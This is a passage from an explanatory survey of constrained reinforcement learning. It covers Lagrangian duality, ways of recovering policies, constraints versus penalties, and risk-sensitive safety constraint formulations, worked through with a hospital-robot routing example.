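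A feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. The dual function is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return for any multiplier λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound. This problem has one variable per constraint and is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

In the two-route example,

g(λ) = max(10 − λ, 4) + 0.3λ.

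The value of g is 6.5 at λ = 5 and 6.1 at λ = 7. Its minimum is 4 + 1.8 = 5.8, at λ = 6, so the dual value equals the best feasible reward. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best expected reward rises with the threshold. If the hospital raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4, the best expected reward would rise by 6 × 0.1, to 6.4.

### When the two values agree

The duality gap is the difference between the dual value and the best feasible return, and strong duality means that this gap is zero. Linear programming theory guarantees strong duality for a finite CMDP whenever a feasible policy exists. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), for instance, gets strong duality from the fact that the objective and the constraint are both linear in the occupancy measure.

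Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove strong duality for problems with continuous states and actions. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin (Slater's condition). The slow route meets this condition because its cost is 0.3 below the threshold.

Their proof is based on how the best return changes with the threshold. In the two-route example, the best return is 4 + 6d for thresholds d between 0 and 1, and 10 for higher thresholds. On a graph, the dual value is the height, at the chosen threshold, of the lowest straight line that never falls below this curve. If the curve never bends upwards, some such line touches it at the threshold, and there is no gap. Paternain and colleagues show that it never does, because averaging the occupancy measures of the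 best policies for two thresholds gives the occupancy measure of a policy whose cost and return are the averages of theirs. The best return at the midpoint threshold is therefore at least the average of the two best returns.

A gap appears if the robot may use only deterministic policies. The best reward is then 4 for every threshold below 1, and jumps to 10 at a threshold of 1. At a threshold of 0.3, the lowest line above this curve has a height of 5.8, but the best permitted policy earns 4, so the gap is 1.8.

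The result is less new than the paper's title suggests, because Altman had shown in the 1990s, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, that under suitable conditions there is no duality gap between the two linear programmes involved. The later paper's more distinctive contribution is its result on neural networks.

Slater's condition also limits how large the best multiplier can be. If a safe policy has room to spare, the best multiplier is at most the return the agent gives up by using that policy, divided by the room to spare. For the slow route, this bound is 1.8 ÷ 0.3 = 6. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to limit how much the best return can change when the threshold moves slightly.

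Strong duality can fail when the transition probabilities are unknown and the policy must do well under the worst of several models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a positive duality gap that disappears when the uncertainty is removed. Duality probably fails because the worst model can change with the policy, so return and cost are no longer linear in a single occupancy measure.

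### What a neural network loses

In a large problem the agent cannot store a separate probability for every state and action, so a neural network computes the probabilities from the state. The network can represent only some policies, and restricting the policies can create a gap, as in the example of the deterministic robot.

Paternain and colleagues bound the loss for networks that can come close to any policy. They call a network ε-universal if, for every policy, some setting of its weights gives action probabilities that differ from the policy's by at most ε in total in each state. The dual value for such a network is at most the true optimum, and falls short of it by no more than

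(B₀ + ΛB) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ is the largest reward per step, B is the largest cost, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. Suppose rewards and costs are at most 1, Λ is 6, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. The shortfall is then at most 7, in a problem where the return could be as high as 100.

That loss is tolerable, but Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use are not universal in this sense. A typical network outputs only the average, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If a robot should pass a pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time, such a network will tend to steer it toward the middle, where the pillar is.

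They tested the effect on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99 percent probability. When they computed the exact best policy for each multiplier, the duality gap was almost zero. When they made the agent treat blocks of neighbouring squares as one, larger blocks produced a larger gap, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

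### Getting a policy back from the dual

Paternain and colleagues conclude that solving the dual gives the same result as solving the original problem, which is true of the value but not always of the policy. In the two-route example, the dual correctly gives a multiplier of 6 and a value of 5.8. But a designer who then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find the best policy with a penalty of 6 may get a robot that always takes the fast route, with an expected cost of 1.

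Szepesvári calls the mistake the scalarization fallacy and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses at random, every strategy gives Alice the same average winnings, but Bob could change his strategy to exploit her unless she also chooses at random. Similarly, the constrained optimum is the policy that would still do well if the multiplier could change in response.

Two years later, the same four authors proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but that a policy can maximise this Lagrangian without solving the constrained problem. They expect this to happen often. An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so whenever the constrained problem requires randomness, the Lagrangian must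 have several maximisers, some of which do not solve the constrained problem.

Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in the region between them. It can stay in either outer region but must leave the middle one after each step. The agent can solve the problem by choosing among the available moves with equal probability. But with low multipliers it spends half its time in the middle, and with a high multiplier on one outer region it stays there forever. When both multipliers equal 1, the best value, every policy scores the same, so the multipliers don't help the agent choose a policy.

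One remedy is to average the policies an algorithm produces as its multiplier moves up and down. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing every policy, and that the constraint holds only on average when one of them is chosen at random. If three of ten stored policies always take the fast route, a designer who picks one of the ten at random has a 30 percent chance of installing one that makes the robot disturb patients on every trip.

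Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the multiplier part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every possible value of the multiplier. After training, the multiplier still rises when the agent exceeds its limit and falls when it stays below. Suppose the two-route robot's multiplier rises by 0.7 after a fast trip and falls by 0.3 after a slow one. The robot goes fast when the multiplier is below 6 and slow when it is above, so the multiplier can hover around 6 only if three trips in ten are fast. Because the multiplier records past costs, the robot gets the right mixture without choosing routes at random.

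They prove that, given a strictly feasible policy and accurate training, the agent satisfies its constraints with probability one and comes close to the best average reward. In a test with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the agent's time, all 100 runs met every requirement. But the guarantee covers only the average over unlimited time. Their algorithm starts the multiplier at 0, so the hospital robot would take the fast route on its first nine trips. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a related method that stores the accumulated violation itself in the state.

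Lu and colleagues want a single policy that the designer can deploy without further changes. They add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, which gives the Lagrangian a unique maximiser for each multiplier. In a test with two actions and a constraint, a standard method kept oscillating, while theirs settled on a policy that satisfied the constraint. If the weight on entropy is 0.1 in the two-route example, a multiplier of about 6.08 makes the robot take the fast route 30 percent of the time, but lowering the multiplier to 6 raises that to 50 percent. A larger weight reduces this sensitivity to errors in the multiplier, but it also makes the agent act randomly where it has no reason to.

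## Why state safety as a constraint instead of a penalty?

A constrained problem is harder to solve than an unconstrained one, so a designer needs a reason to pose it. In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, without endorsing a particular algorithm. They argued that a designer should specify safety separately from the task, and that constraints are the natural way to do it.

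Ray and colleagues start from engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. A constraint expresses this directly. A designer who has only a reward must choose a penalty for going near a hazard, and they see two problems with that. First, the designer cannot work out the right penalty from the safety requirement before running the learning algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not require the agent to be safe while it learns.

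### Knowing the right penalty in advance

Strong duality guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists in a finite problem with a feasible policy. But the multiplier is hard to know beforehand, because it depends on the reward as well as the safety requirement. In the two-route example it was 6. If the hospital raises the reward for the fast route from 10 to 13 and keeps the limit at 0.3, the right multiplier rises to 9. A robot still using the old penalty of 6 would then take the fast route on every trip.

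In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks. The best multiplier varied greatly from task to task. On the four navigation tasks, the fixed multiplier they picked with hindsight did about as well as a standard rule that adjusts the multiplier during training. So a fixed penalty can work, but to find it they trained 250 policies per task.

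A more efficient search for a penalty needs fewer runs. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties throughout deep learning, gives the example of a neural network in which at least half the parameters must be zero. Finding a good penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. None of 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude hit the target. When the multiplier adjusted automatically, 15 of the same 20 numbers worked as its step size. *Position* concedes that a finer search might have found a good penalty. Neither test involved reinforcement learning.

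Constrained methods need tuning too. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the OmniSafe software library, warns that results are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Ramirez and colleagues answer that a bad step size leads to a poor solution to the intended problem, whereas a bad penalty changes the problem itself. The distinction is fair, but either mistake can produce an unsafe robot.

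### Two kinds of penalty that work

The argument for a constraint is weaker when the limit is zero. In a finite problem with a feasible policy, any penalty above the right multiplier then gives a policy that meets the limit, so the designer only needs to choose a large enough penalty. For example, if the hospital tolerates no disturbance, any penalty above 6 makes the robot correctly take the slow route. In practice, however, *CSPO* (2026) notes that a very large penalty can make the learning updates noisier and the agent too cautious.

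A designer can also penalise only the excess over the limit. Suppose the hospital deducts 10 points for each unit by which a policy's expected cost exceeds 0.3. A robot that always goes fast then scores 10 − 7 = 3, and one that goes fast on 30 percent of trips scores 5.8, the highest possible. Any deduction above 6 points per unit makes the same policy best. However, *CSPO* points out that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, usually requires an infinitely large coefficient to match the constrained solution exactly. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) adds that an earlier exact penalty method requires a coefficient above the largest Lagrange multiplier but gives no suitable range for it.

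This second penalty includes the threshold and depends on the policy's expected cost, so the designer cannot build it into an ordinary reward as a fixed deduction per step. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. The argument against fixed penalties therefore supports stating the limit, which a designer can do with either a constraint or a penalty on the excess.

### Safety during training

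Ray and colleagues write that formulating safety as constraints, and keeping to them during exploration, resolves both problems they identify with penalties. This depends mostly on keeping to the constraints during exploration, and they acknowledge that the CMDP framework does not by itself provide a way to do that.

A fixed penalty has the advantage of discouraging harm from the first step. Ramirez and colleagues note that designers typically start an adaptive multiplier at zero, so the agent is not penalized for harm at first, and the multiplier rises only once the measured cost exceeds the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that adaptive multipliers also overshoot and oscillate, which leads agents to break their constraints during training.

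A constraint provides a standard for judging the training. If the limit is one contact in a hundred trips, anyone can check whether the robot met it in its first month, whereas a penalty of 6 points per contact sets no limit to check against.

### Is one reward enough?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If that is true, separate cost functions may be convenient but are never necessary. Ray and colleagues cite the hypothesis for a different purpose, arguing that if rewards can express any goal, cost functions should be able to express a vast range of limits on behaviour.

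*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a ranking of outcomes and of gambles over outcomes, and proves that a single reward can capture the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences between two futures change when the same event is added before both. Constrained goals can violate two of the four standard axioms.

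The first is independence, which says that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A when either would be part of the same gamble. The hospital prefers always taking the slow route to always taking the fast one, because the fast one breaks the limit of 0.3. Suppose the robot must take the slow route on 70 percent of trips, chosen at random, and the hospital picks the route for the rest. The hospital now prefers the fast route for those trips, because the overall expected cost is exactly 0.3, which is within the limit, and the expected reward is 5.8 instead of 4.

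The second is continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the policy that goes fast on 30 percent of trips, B the always-slow policy and C the always-fast one. A is better than B, but mixing in even a little of C breaks the limit and makes the result unacceptable, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats such cases as counterexamples to the hypothesis. Its example is an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk within what it can survive. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises the possibility that the goals which break the axioms are unreasonable instead. This has some merit. If every disturbance harms one patient by the same amount,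 the harm does not jump when the rate passes 30 percent, and a fixed penalty per disturbance describes the harm better than a limit does.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints, because in general no combined reward over the same states and actions will solve them. He also reads the hypothesis as advice to work on single-reward problems first, and he largely accepts that advice. An algorithm for a constrained problem can keep adjusting the weights on reward and cost while a single-reward method improves the policy, so better single-reward methods also help with constrained problems.

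This suggests that the dispute is partly about whether the reward may change over time. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that stationary rewards, which depend only on the state and action, cannot express a class of problems that includes constrained ones. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoids this limitation by making the multiplier part of the state.

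*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) proposes building robot tasks entirely out of constraints, so that the algorithm rather than the designer sets the weights between them.

### A constraint as a point on a curve

Multi-objective reinforcement learning treats return and cost as two goals to trade off. Plotting the best achievable return for each level of cost gives a curve called the Pareto frontier, where no policy can improve on one goal without getting worse on the other. Spoor and colleagues describe solving a constrained problem as choosing the point on this curve at the cost limit. The slope at that point is the return the agent gives up per unit of cost avoided, which is also the right Lagrange multiplier.

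Their results show why a designer might want to see the curve before setting a limit. In a task where a simulated robot moves to a series of goals, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the return of the best fixed multiplier from about 24 to 6. In a task where the robot runs in circles, the same change reduced it only from about 45 to 43. A designer who saw both curves might readily accept the stricter limit in the second task but think hard about it in the first. However, drawing the curve requires training many policies, some of them unsafe.

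Ray and colleagues prefer constraints to the multi-objective approach because safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for motor temperature or noise on a ward, but much less so for collisions with patients. Going from one collision a month to none is a real gain, but a constraint that allows one a month gives the robot no incentive to reduce collisions further once it meets that limit.

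Ramirez and colleagues offer a better reason to use a constraint. They recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. If a regulator has set a maximum, relaxing the constraint visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient looks like routine tuning.

### Three criticisms from 2015

García and Fernández had listed three drawbacks of the constrained criterion four years before Ray and colleagues made their proposal.

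Their first complaint is that the threshold is hard to choose and can easily be too permissive or too restrictive. A separate cost function makes the threshold easier to interpret, because a hospital can discuss contacts per hundred trips more sensibly than a minimum return, but the hospital still has to pick the number. Spoor and colleagues observe that researchers often set the limit arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is for the task. *SB-TRPO* (2025) avoids the choice by setting the limit to zero. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that the agent almost surely never incurs any. A zero limit suits harms that nobody should tolerate, but in many tasks no useful policy can meet it.

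The second drawback is that the criterion does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. Separating cost from reward does not fix this either, because the average cost can look acceptable while some runs go very badly. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car learned to drive to goals under a standard Lagrangian method. The mean cost during training was about 17 per run, but the worst tenth of runs had costs of at least 51. Even a cost limit of zero does not protect the agent while it learns. *SB-TRPO* assumes that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting, and leaves safe exploration out of its scope.

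García and Fernández also object that these methods equate risk with the return or its variance, which is unsuitable for most dangerous tasks. Much of the work they classified under the criterion does this, and their formal definition describes the constrained quantity as a function related to the return. A separate cost function avoids the problem because it can count collisions regardless of how they affect the return. Geibel and Wysotzki, whose work the survey covers, had already used a separate signal for error states, though as a penalty. Ray and colleagues agree, and reject limits on the variance or minimum of the return because, they argue, such limits confuse task performance with safety.

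### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Critics say constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply in part that agents can learn costs from people, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a specification is easier to learn when it is divided into "do"s and "don't"s, because an algorithm that uses a problem's structure can search fewer possibilities. They expect the "don't"s to transfer better between tasks.

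The 2019 paper tests neither conjecture, but the two-route example gives some support to the one about transfer. When the fast route's reward rose from 10 to 13, the cost function and the limit of 0.3 still described what the hospital wanted, but the penalty of 6 no longer did. A designer can therefore reuse a constraint in a new task more safely than a penalty, if the cost function was right to begin with.

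## What kinds of safety constraint are there?

A designer who sets a limit must also decide what it applies to. A limit of 1 on a robot's cost could apply to the average over many episodes (complete runs of the task), to every episode, or to every step. A policy can meet one of these limits and fail the others. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Akifumi Wachi, Xun Shen and Yanan Sui describe seven common versions and argue that two of them cover the other five.

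### Seven formulations

In the formulas below, cₜ is the cost at step t, U is a set of unsafe states, d is a cost threshold and δ is a probability threshold. Each sum runs over the steps of one episode.

| Constraint | Formula | A fitting use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | Average energy use |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γᵗ1(sₜ ∈ U)] ≤ d | A robot at a disaster site |
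| Joint chance constraint | Pr(sₜ ∈ U for some t) ≤ δ | Landing a spacecraft |
| Expected cost per step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | Staff time across many cases |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | Pr(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 | Fuel in a tank |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | Pr(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t | Force from a robot's motors |
| Almost-sure cost per step, varying limits | Pr(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | Speed limits along a road |

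The first row is the standard CMDP constraint. It is popular because expected cost adds up in the same way as expected return, so a designer can combine the two in a Lagrangian. The second row is a special case in which the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. It suits a designer who can identify which states are unsafe but has no finer measure of harm.

A joint chance constraint limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode. The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent stays there, which makes sense when entering an unsafe state ends the episode, as in a crash landing.

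Expected cost per step is an average over episodes, taken separately at each step. The New York tax office had a similar constraint, because it had to keep average use of staff time within a limit in every round.

The last three rows are almost-sure constraints, meaning they must hold with probability one. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a car, which can run out of fuel even if its expected consumption is within the tank's capacity. A limit at each step suits cases where a single violation can cause serious damage. For instance, Kushwaha and colleagues note that exceeding a robot's torque limit even once can ruin its hardware.

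Stricter constraints usually reduce the return. In the two-route example, the hospital robot earns 5.8 on average under a limit of 0.3 on expected cost. An almost-sure limit of 0.3 rules out the fast route completely, so the robot earns only 4.

### Two policies with the same expected cost

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a cost of 0 or 1, and costs are not discounted. A state is unsafe if its cost is 1. A steady policy has a total cost of 1 in every episode, at a random step. A volatile policy has no cost in 99 episodes out of 100, and in the other it has a cost of 1 at every step, for a total of 100.

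| Constrained quantity | Steady policy | Volatile policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | 1 | 1 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one visit | 1 | 0.01 |
| Expected cost at each step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest possible cumulative cost | 1 | 100 |
| Highest possible cost at each step | 1 | 1 |

Only two of the seven constraints distinguish between these policies. Only the volatile policy satisfies a joint chance constraint with δ at 0.05, and only the steady policy satisfies an almost-sure limit of 1 on cumulative cost. Either policy might have a cost of 1 at any step, so the almost-sure limits per step can't distinguish between them, even though these limits sound the strictest.

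The right choice depends on what the costs represent. If each unit is a patient woken at night, the volatile policy is worse, because a ward can cope with one per trip but not with a hundred at once. If each unit is a minute on fire, the volatile policy is much better, because it avoids fire altogether in 99 episodes out of 100.

A policy with a lower expected cost can be more dangerous. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that can reach its goal by two paths. The first path has a lower average cost but a longer tail of bad outcomes, so its cost is more likely to exceed 10. If a cost above 10 means catastrophe, a designer who compares only the averages will pick the more dangerous path.

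### Variance, quantiles and CVaR

Other constraints limit how much an outcome varies, or how bad its worst cases are. For finance, Wachi, Shen and Sui recommend limiting the variance of the return. A similar limit on the variance of total cost would distinguish the steady policy, whose variance is 0, from the volatile policy, whose variance is 99.

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) distinguishes this from a limit on the variance of the reward at each step, which some researchers use because it gives an upper bound on the variance of the total. The bound can be very loose. In the example, the cost per step has a variance of 0.0099 under both policies, so the variance of the total over 100 steps is at most 100² × 0.0099, or 99. The actual variance of the total is 99 under the volatile policy and 0 under the steady one.

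Variance also lacks the linear structure that makes expected costs easy to handle. If one policy always returns 0 and another always returns 2, choosing between them by coin toss gives an average return of 1 and a variance of 1, although each policy alone has zero variance. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) gives an example with eight states in which the agent can get an average return of −2, 0 or 2 with no variance, but the values in between only by acting at random. The achievable pairs of mean and variance therefore do not form a convex set.

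Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that even deciding whether zero variance is possible is NP-hard. In their construction, half of all runs end immediately with a return of 0, and the other half pass through a series of choices. The variance is zero only if the rewards from those choices add up to 0, and finding such choices is a version of the subset-sum problem.

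A quantile constraint ignores the spread and looks at a single point in the distribution. The 95 percent quantile of the cost is the lowest value that the cost stays at or below in at least 95 percent of episodes. Keeping this quantile at or below d is equivalent to requiring

Pr(total cost > d) ≤ 0.05,

which is a chance constraint on cumulative cost. For the steady policy the 95 percent quantile is 1, and for the volatile policy it is 0, because the bad episodes are too rare to count. At 99.5 percent the volatile policy's quantile jumps to 100. The designer therefore has to choose a percentage that is high enough to include the disasters.

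Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes, so it includes costs beyond the quantile. In the worst 5 percent of the volatile policy's episodes, one in five has a cost of 100 and the rest have none, so the CVaR is 20. The steady policy's CVaR is 1. CVaR is never lower than the matching quantile, so a policy that satisfies a CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint with the same cost limit and fraction of episodes.

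Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer should use CVaR to set premiums, because the amount it pays depends on the size of each loss. They think a self-driving car company needs the quantile, because it wants to guarantee a low probability of accidents. The quantile works if all accidents are about equally bad, but it cannot distinguish a dented bumper from a fatal crash if both exceed the limit.

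To calculate CVaR, a computer can use the formula

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(X − ν, 0)] / q },

where X is the total cost and q is the worst fraction. For the volatile policy with q at 0.05, setting ν to 0 gives 1/0.05 = 20, and setting it to 100 gives 100. The minimum is 20, as before.

In practice, an agent has to estimate the tail from few bad episodes. Jung and colleagues criticise an earlier method that estimates the mean and variance and assumes a normal distribution. For the volatile policy, that method would put the average cost of the worst 1 percent of episodes at about 27, when it is 100. Jung and colleagues instead fit a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the tail alone. With this curve, their algorithm met its chance constraint after training.

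### When one constraint can stand in for another

Wachi, Shen and Sui compare formulations by their feasible policies. One formulation transforms into another if, for every constraint of the first kind, there is a constraint of the second kind with the same feasible policies. For example, a constraint on expected visits to unsafe states transforms into one on expected cumulative cost if the designer sets the cost to 1 in those states.

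A conservative approximation is a weaker relation, which requires only that every policy that satisfies the second constraint also satisfies the first. A designer can then solve the problem with the second constraint and be sure of meeting the first, though perhaps with a lower return. The definition does not limit how much lower the return can be, and even a constraint that no policy can satisfy would qualify.

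They state three theorems:

- Expected cumulative cost and expected visits both transform into expected cost per step.
- Expected cost per step, without discounting, is a conservative approximation of a joint chance constraint.
- Almost-sure cumulative cost and almost-sure cost per step with a fixed limit both transform into almost-sure cost per step with varying limits.

The second theorem follows from the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no higher than the sum of their probabilities. The sum counts an episode once for every event that happens in it, so it can overcount but never undercount. For visits to unsafe states, this gives

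Pr(sₜ ∈ U for some t) ≤ Σ Pr(sₜ ∈ U) = E[number of visits].

If the designer limits the probability of a visit at each step, and these limits add up to δ, the probability of any visit is at most δ. This follows directly from the limits, without the first theorem. Wachi, Shen and Sui's proof needs that theorem because it stops at the expected number of visits.

The bound is tight when visits are rare and independent. With a probability of 0.001 at each of 100 independent steps, the bound is 0.1 and the true probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. Over 2,000 steps the bound rises to 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound is also loose when visits cluster. The volatile policy makes one visit per episode on average, so its bound is 1, but its true probability of a visit is 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that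 a suitable cumulative constraint can imply a chance constraint on staying in a safe set, but that the two are not equivalent.

Geibel and Wysotzki removed the overcounting by ending the episode at the first visit, but this works only without discounting. If γ is 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so a limit of 0.01 would permit a crash at that step in about 2.7 percent of episodes.

### Can a total budget become a limit at each step?

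The other two theorems use a variable for the remaining budget. Let η₀ = d, and after each step let

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / γ.

After each step, the agent subtracts the cost from its remaining budget and divides the result by the discount factor γ. It divides because later costs are discounted, so the same budget covers more of them. With a budget of 1, a first cost of 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the remaining budget is (1 − 0.5)/0.95, or about 0.53.

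If the cost cₜ is at most the budget ηₜ at a given step, the next budget ηₜ₊₁ is at least 0. Costs are never negative, so once the budget falls below 0 it stays below 0. The total discounted cost therefore stays within d exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ at every step. This appears to turn a limit on the total into a limit at each step.

Fixed limits on the cost of each step cannot always replace a budget on total cost. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with a cost of 0 or 1, and a total budget of 1 with no discounting. The budget permits the cost patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 1). To permit both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the limit on each step must be at least 1, but those limits also permit (1, 1).

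Changing the cost function does not help. Any rule with fixed limits permits some set of actions at the first step and some set at the second. Unless the second state includes information about what happened at the first step, the agent can combine any permitted first action with any permitted second one.

The remaining budget avoids the problem because it depends on what the agent has already done. The second limit is 0 if the agent has used up its budget and 1 if it hasn't. The third theorem is therefore correct only if the limits may depend on the history of the episode. The survey's formal definition instead fixes one limit per step in advance, which works for speed limits on a known road but not for a budget.

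The formulation with varying limits comes from *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* by Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023). They assume the agent learns each limit only when it reaches that step, which allows a limit to depend on earlier costs. On this reading, an almost-sure cumulative cost constraint can be transformed into this formulation.

A more serious problem with the first theorem is that its limits can depend on the policy. For an expected cost, Wachi, Shen and Sui set the limit at each step to E[ηₜ], the average remaining budget under the policy. If the agent chooses the costly action with probability p at the first step and q at the second, the cumulative constraint is p + q ≤ 1. The limit on q is therefore 1 − p, which the designer cannot set without knowing the policy. Fixed limits on p and q allow a rectangle of policies, which the designer can fit inside the triangle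 allowed by the budget. Limiting both to 0.5 does this, for example, but excludes the policy that always spends the budget at the first step. Fixed limits on expected cost per step are therefore only a conservative approximation of a limit on expected cumulative cost.

Wachi and colleagues went further in 2023 and claimed that a limit on expected visits transforms into an almost-sure limit at each step. But they also say that their formulation does not cover expected cumulative costs, and expected visits are one such cost. The later survey instead groups the limit on expected visits with the expected-cost constraints, which makes more sense.

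Wachi, Shen and Sui recommend limits per step partly because they are easier to handle than cumulative ones. Checking one step is easier than predicting a whole episode, but an agent that checks only the current step can still get trapped. Suppose the hospital robot has ten units of battery and spends six going down a passage. Each step was within the remaining charge, but the robot now needs six units to get back and has only four. Wachi and colleagues recognise this problem and assume that the agent can call an emergency stop when no safe action remains.

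### Putting the budget into the state

The agent needs the history only to work out its remaining budget, so the designer can add that number to the state. In the two-step example, the agent then sees at the second step whether it has 0 or 1 left and can choose accordingly.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), where "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented", bases a method on this idea. The method adds the remaining budget to the state and updates it after each cost. The agent gets its normal reward while the budget is at least 0 and a large penalty instead once the budget is negative. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with no constraint, so a designer can use almost any reinforcement learning algorithm without changing it.

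They prove that, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy for the new problem also solves the almost-sure problem, provided some policy avoids the penalty altogether. Computers need a finite penalty, and for any finite penalty the usual planning equation holds. As the penalty grows, the optimal value approaches that of the infinite case. However, a finite penalty may not deter rare violations. Suppose an action on the last step adds 1 to the reward but exceeds the budget once in a thousand times. With a penalty of 200, the expected loss is about 0.2, which is less than the gain of 1, so the agent will take the action.

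McMahan and Zhu show why an agent needs to keep track of its costs. Suppose the first step has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step the agent can earn 10 points at a cost of 1, but the total cost must never exceed 1. An agent that tracks its costs can take the reward whenever the first cost was 0, and so earns 5 points on average, while one that doesn't must always refuse and earns nothing. The difference grows without limit as the reward increases.

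When the state includes the running total of costs, the agent doesn't need to act randomly, as it often does under an expected-cost limit. But the problem is harder to solve. McMahan and Zhu prove that it is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem: each step offers an item with a value (the reward) and a weight (the cost), and the agent must choose the most valuable set that fits the budget. The difficulty depends on how many different totals the costs can produce. With whole-number costs and a budget of 25, the remaining budget has only 26 possible values, but costs with many decimal places can produce a huge number of totals. For such costs, McMahan and Zhu offer an efficient algorithm that finds a policy that may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount.

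Sootla and colleagues tested their method on several simulated tasks. For one, they trained five policies to swing up a pendulum and ran each 100 times. Every run stayed within the budget, while two standard methods that constrain expected cost exceeded it in some runs. This is strong evidence, though 500 runs without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6 percent. In a more complicated navigation task, a few of their method's runs exceeded the budget.

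Limiting the average cost can still leave many runs unsafe, even when actions have deterministic effects. In a double-pendulum task, the standard methods learned to perform well from some starting positions and to keep costs low from others. The average cost satisfied the constraint, but the costs of many individual runs did not.

Sootla and colleagues also removed the budget from the state but kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, this made the agent too cautious, and it left much of its budget unused. Including the budget in the state also lets a designer change the limit after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from some runs that broke the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 made the policies more reliable. But the method does not prevent violations during training,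 while the agent is still learning what uses up its budget.

### Penalising the excess

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object that Sauté RL penalises all violations equally, so the agent gets little guidance on how to reduce a large one. They limit the expected excess, E[max(X − b, 0)], where X is the total cost and b is the budget. With a budget of 1, the steady policy has no excess and the volatile policy has an expected excess of 0.99.

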